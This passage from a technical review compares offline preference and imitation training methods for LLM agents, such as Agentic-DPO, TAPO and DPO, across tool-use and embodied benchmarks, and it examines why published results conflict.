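| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
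| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

Agentic-DPO and GRPO are effectively tied with the largest model. The 1.4-point difference amounts to fewer than two of the 115 retail cases, and the standard deviations are 3.5 and 2.5 points. Agentic-DPO leads by 3.1 points with each of the smaller models, which is more convincing but still only about four cases. Matching GRPO is a good result because Agentic-DPO needs far less computation per training step and never runs the environment during training.

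#### What the rewritten data contributes

Chen and Yuille highlight the rise from 21.7% with SFT to 41.4% with Agentic-DPO. This combines the effect of the rewriting with that of the preference training. SFT on rewritten data allows one to separate them for the 9-billion-parameter model:

| Benchmark | SFT | Gain from rewritten data | Further gain from Agentic-DPO | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
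| StableToolBench | 78.5 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 94.1 |
| StableToolBench, reworded tasks | 74.2 | 15.9 | 1.9 | 92.0 |
| τ-bench | 21.7 | 2.1 | 17.6 | 41.4 |
| Mind2Web | 45.6 | 6.8 | 12.0 | 64.4 |

On StableToolBench, nearly all of the improvement comes from the rewritten data, and a developer could get most of it with SFT alone. On τ-bench, almost 90% of the gain comes from the rest of the method.

That remaining gain isn't necessarily due to the comparison with losing actions, because it also includes the effect of the SFT term. Chen and Yuille don't report a version that continues SFT for the same number of steps without the preference term. DFT's results also suggest that better use of the expert runs can produce large gains. Without any losing examples, DFT raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 21.7% to 33.0% on τ-bench, a rise more than half as large as Agentic-DPO's.

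#### Weak points in the baselines

With the largest model, ETO scored 20.9%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points across three seeds. The best and worst runs were therefore at least 20 points apart, so one or two of them probably collapsed. Chen and Yuille attribute this to the high variance of learning from whole runs. Luck in τ-bench could also have contributed, because whole-run DPO attributes it to the agent. But neither explanation accounts for a failure at only one size. With the two smaller models, ETO beat both SFT and DFT, and its standard deviation was about two points. Poor settings for the largest model might explain the failure, and Chen and Yuille don't describe how they tuned the baselines.

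GRPO may also have scored lower than it could have. On StableToolBench, it reached 88.6% with the largest model, below the 92.2% for SFT on rewritten data. Chen and Yuille explain that the four samples in each GRPO group often all had the same score and so gave no training signal. Larger groups or harder tasks would reduce the problem.

Mind2Web, StableToolBench and τ-bench aren't equally informative. Mind2Web measures agreement with recorded human actions, and StableToolBench seems to have been used similarly, because Chen and Yuille refer to a single-turn exact-match evaluation. Agentic-DPO trains directly on the expert's next action, which suits this kind of test. Only τ-bench clearly scores finished tasks. However, its training data consists of released retail runs, the test uses the original retail tasks, and Chen and Yuille don't describe how they kept the two apart. Any overlap would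 help all the trained models, so the differences between methods are more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

A separate test avoids this problem. Chen and Yuille trained the largest model on ToolACE, a collection of tool-use conversations, and tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. On its "live" tasks, the untrained model scored 56.1%, SFT lowered this to 51.5%, and Agentic-DPO raised it to 57.2%. On the other tasks, the scores were 82.7%, 81.9% and 84.2%, in the same order. Agentic-DPO's gains over the untrained model are small, but it didn't make the model worse at using unfamiliar tools, as SFT did.

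### TAPO and learning without pairs

In *Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents*, Zhou, Li and Zeng (2026) used the same three environments as the ETO experiments, with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. Their method, TAPO, learns from a mixture of successful and failed runs without pairing them.

The agent first learns from expert runs through SFT, then attempts each task several times. Each run gets a reward of 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, and TAPO standardises the rewards across each task's runs, as SWiFt does. With one success and three failures, the success gets a weight of 1.5 and each failure gets −0.5. If every run of a task fails, TAPO drops the task.

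TAPO differs from SWiFt in how it applies the weight $A_i$ of run $i$ to each token. Let $w$ be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. TAPO maximises

$$\min\big(w A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(w,\, 0.8,\, 1.1)\, A_i\big)$$

where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. Once a token in a failed run has lost 20% of its original probability, the gradient for that token becomes zero and training stops pushing it down. A token in a successful run similarly gets no further push after a rise of 10%. This removes SWiFt's incentive to keep lowering the probability of bad runs forever.

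TAPO also skips tokens that the model is almost certain about, such as those that complete a fixed phrase. It trains only on positions where the entropy exceeds 0.01, which leaves out about half of the tokens. It then adds a small SFT term on the successful runs to the loss.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B, with eight attempts at each test task. NSR gives every successful run a weight of +1 and every failed run −1. PMPO-AR also learns from both kinds of run, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

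| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68.7 | 81.7 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 74.2 |
| DPO | 74.3 | 82.4 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| Filtered imitation | 82.1 | 84.7 | 79.2 | 92.2 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| PMPO-AR | 72.5 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 90.7 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| NSR | 78.4 | 87.9 | 80.7 | 91.2 | 89.8 | 85.6 |
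| TAPO | 81.9 | 90.2 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 89.4 |

Filtered imitation beats DPO on all five tests, the opposite of what Song and colleagues found. NSR, a simple method that uses failures without preference pairs, scores 5.4 points higher than DPO on average.

Zhou and colleagues also list an average of 69.4 for ETO, but this isn't a fair comparison because the scores come from Song and colleagues, who reported them for Llama-2-7B, a much older model. Qwen3-4B averages 74.2 after SFT alone. Zhou and colleagues have no baseline that applies DPO to single steps, so their results don't show whether TAPO's token-level training is better than training on step pairs.

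#### Where TAPO's gain comes from

Zhou and colleagues removed parts of TAPO one at a time. When they removed its main loss, only imitation of successful runs remained, and the scores were identical to those of filtered imitation.

| Version | WebShop | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successes only | 82.1 | 79.2 | 83.8 |
| TAPO on all tokens | 79.9 | 82.1 | 88.9 |
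| TAPO without the SFT term | 79.3 | 82.8 | 93.7 |
| Full TAPO | 81.9 | 84.5 | 94.6 |

On WebShop, learning from failed trajectories did no better than imitating successful ones. On unseen tasks, it added 5.3 points on ScienceWorld and 10.8 on ALFWorld. Zhou and colleagues got about half of each gain before they restricted training to uncertain tokens.

The other half depends on the choice of threshold. Averaged over the two unseen tests, TAPO scored 89.6 with a threshold of 0.01, 85.5 with no threshold, 84.0 with 0.04 and 78.8 with 0.4, while NSR scored 85.3 and PMPO-AR 86.3. TAPO is therefore clearly ahead of the other unpaired methods only at the threshold that Zhou and colleagues selected, and they compared thresholds on the test tasks.

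The number of training epochs matters about as much. In the main comparison, TAPO's WebShop and ScienceWorld scores match its results after three epochs, but its score on unseen ALFWorld tasks matches its result after five. With three epochs everywhere, TAPO would average 86.0 on WebShop and the two unseen tests, compared with 83.0 for NSR, 81.7 for filtered imitation and 77.7 for DPO. After six epochs, its average is 82.1. The amount of sampled data also shrank from epoch to epoch, which suggests that TAPO collected new runs during training. It is unclear from the paper whether the baselines were also trained on newly collected runs, or whether their number of epochs was also chosen separately for each benchmark.

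DPO's settings are uncertain here too. Zhou and colleagues report one post-training learning rate per model (0.000006 for Qwen3-4B) but no $\beta$. If DPO used that rate, its learning rate was six times ETO's. They also found that TAPO did slightly worse with Qwen3-8B than with the smaller Qwen3-4B, and suggest that a poorly chosen learning rate may be one reason, which could also have affected a baseline.

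### Why the results conflict

| | Song and colleagues | Mukherjee and colleagues | Chen and Yuille | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5, 2B to 9B | Qwen3-4B |
| Feedback used in training | Program's score, graded or binary | GPT-4o's rating | None for Agentic-DPO, which assumes the expert is right | Success or failure |
| Winners in DPO pairs | Mostly expert runs | The model's own responses | Expert actions | Not specified |
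| What each DPO pair compares | Whole runs | Final responses or single steps | Single actions | Apparently whole runs |
| DPO against filtered imitation | DPO better | About equal or DPO much worse | Not tested | DPO worse |
| Known settings for DPO | Learning rate, β, epochs | None | β, SFT weight, number of rounds | Learning rate, possibly |

#### The strength of filtered imitation

The clearest conflict is between Song and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, who used the same environments. Averaging each method's improvement over SFT across the five tests shows where they differ:

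| Average gain over SFT | DPO | Filtered imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 6.0 | 10.2 |

DPO helped by a similar amount in both studies, but filtered imitation barely helped in one and helped a great deal in the other. The main question is why the results for filtered imitation differed.

Song and colleagues' best-of-ten scores offer a good explanation. Choosing the best of ten attempts raised their SFT agent's average by only 2.5 points, so the agent rarely succeeded on a later attempt at a task it had failed, which left it few new successes to copy. Copying successes raised the average of Zhou and colleagues' agent by 10.2 points, so that agent must have produced more useful runs. Their model was newer and they sampled several runs per task, though differences in the expert data could also have contributed.

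Song and colleagues' experiment without expert runs fits this explanation. They sampled the untuned Llama model at a temperature of 1.0, which produces varied runs, and filtered imitation helped a great deal. Before choosing a method, a developer can check for this variation by letting the SFT agent attempt some tasks ten times each. If the best attempt is usually much better than the average one, filtered imitation has many better runs to learn from. If not, expert runs on the failed tasks are likely to be more useful, either for more SFT or as the preferred runs in DPO pairs.

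#### The type of reward

The type of reward doesn't explain why DPO beat filtered imitation in some experiments and did worse in others. ETO beat filtered imitation with graded rewards on WebShop and ScienceWorld and with binary rewards on ALFWorld. DPO did worse than filtered imitation both with GPT-4o's graded ratings and in the TAPO experiments.

The TAPO experiments are further evidence against the idea that DPO performs worse because preference pairs discard the size of the reward. TAPO and NSR used only success or failure, so there was no information about size to discard. Pairing does exclude tasks on which every run succeeds, which filtered imitation can still use, but this is a loss of examples, not of information about reward size.

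#### Settings and effort

DPO won when researchers were proposing a DPO method and lost when they were proposing an alternative. This pattern could arise without anyone deliberately weakening a baseline, because researchers naturally spend more time on their own method and DPO is sensitive to settings that SFT doesn't have. The effect of these settings can be large. Song and colleagues' training on step pairs collapsed, and gentler settings prevented the collapse.

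The evidence that DPO was run with poor settings is strongest in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, where DPO lowered the quality rating below the untrained model's every time. It is weaker in the TAPO experiments, where DPO improved on SFT in all five tests. There, filtered imitation may have been the better method for that agent, or DPO may have needed a lower learning rate. Chen and Yuille's ETO baseline probably had a problem only with the largest model.

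#### Unfamiliar tasks

Learning from failures often helps more on tasks unlike those in training. In Song and colleagues' ScienceWorld results, ETO's lead over filtered imitation grows from 2.2 points on seen tasks to 10.7 on unseen ones. In Zhou and colleagues' ALFWorld results, filtered imitation scores 8.4 points lower on unseen tasks than on seen ones, while DPO scores 4.2 lower and TAPO 1.0 lower. But on ScienceWorld, Zhou and colleagues' DPO and filtered-imitation agents lose almost the same number of points on unseen tasks, and in Song and colleagues' ALFWorld results ETO's lead barely changes. Still, a developer who tests only on familiar tasks may underestimate methods that use failed runs.

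### Offline training and online reinforcement learning in 2026

Recent research on agents mostly treats online reinforcement learning as the standard to match and offline training as the alternative that needs fewer resources. *DRIFT* (2026), which separates the collection of runs from training and then fine-tunes on weighted runs, describes online reinforcement learning as effective for multi-turn tasks but too resource-intensive, because every update needs complete new runs. It describes SFT as efficient but prone to a mismatch between training and use. Chen and Yuille similarly present Agentic-DPO as a way to reach GRPO's results with fewer resources, and TAPO takes its standardised rewards and clipping from GRPO.

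Fireworks AI's recipe for its customers also still uses DPO, as does Da and colleagues' *Agent-RLVR*, despite being named after reinforcement learning. DPO and reinforcement learning are less distinct than their names suggest, since repeated rounds of DPO become a form of online training if the rounds are short enough. Most of the direct comparisons use models with at most 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about which method works best for the largest commercial agents.
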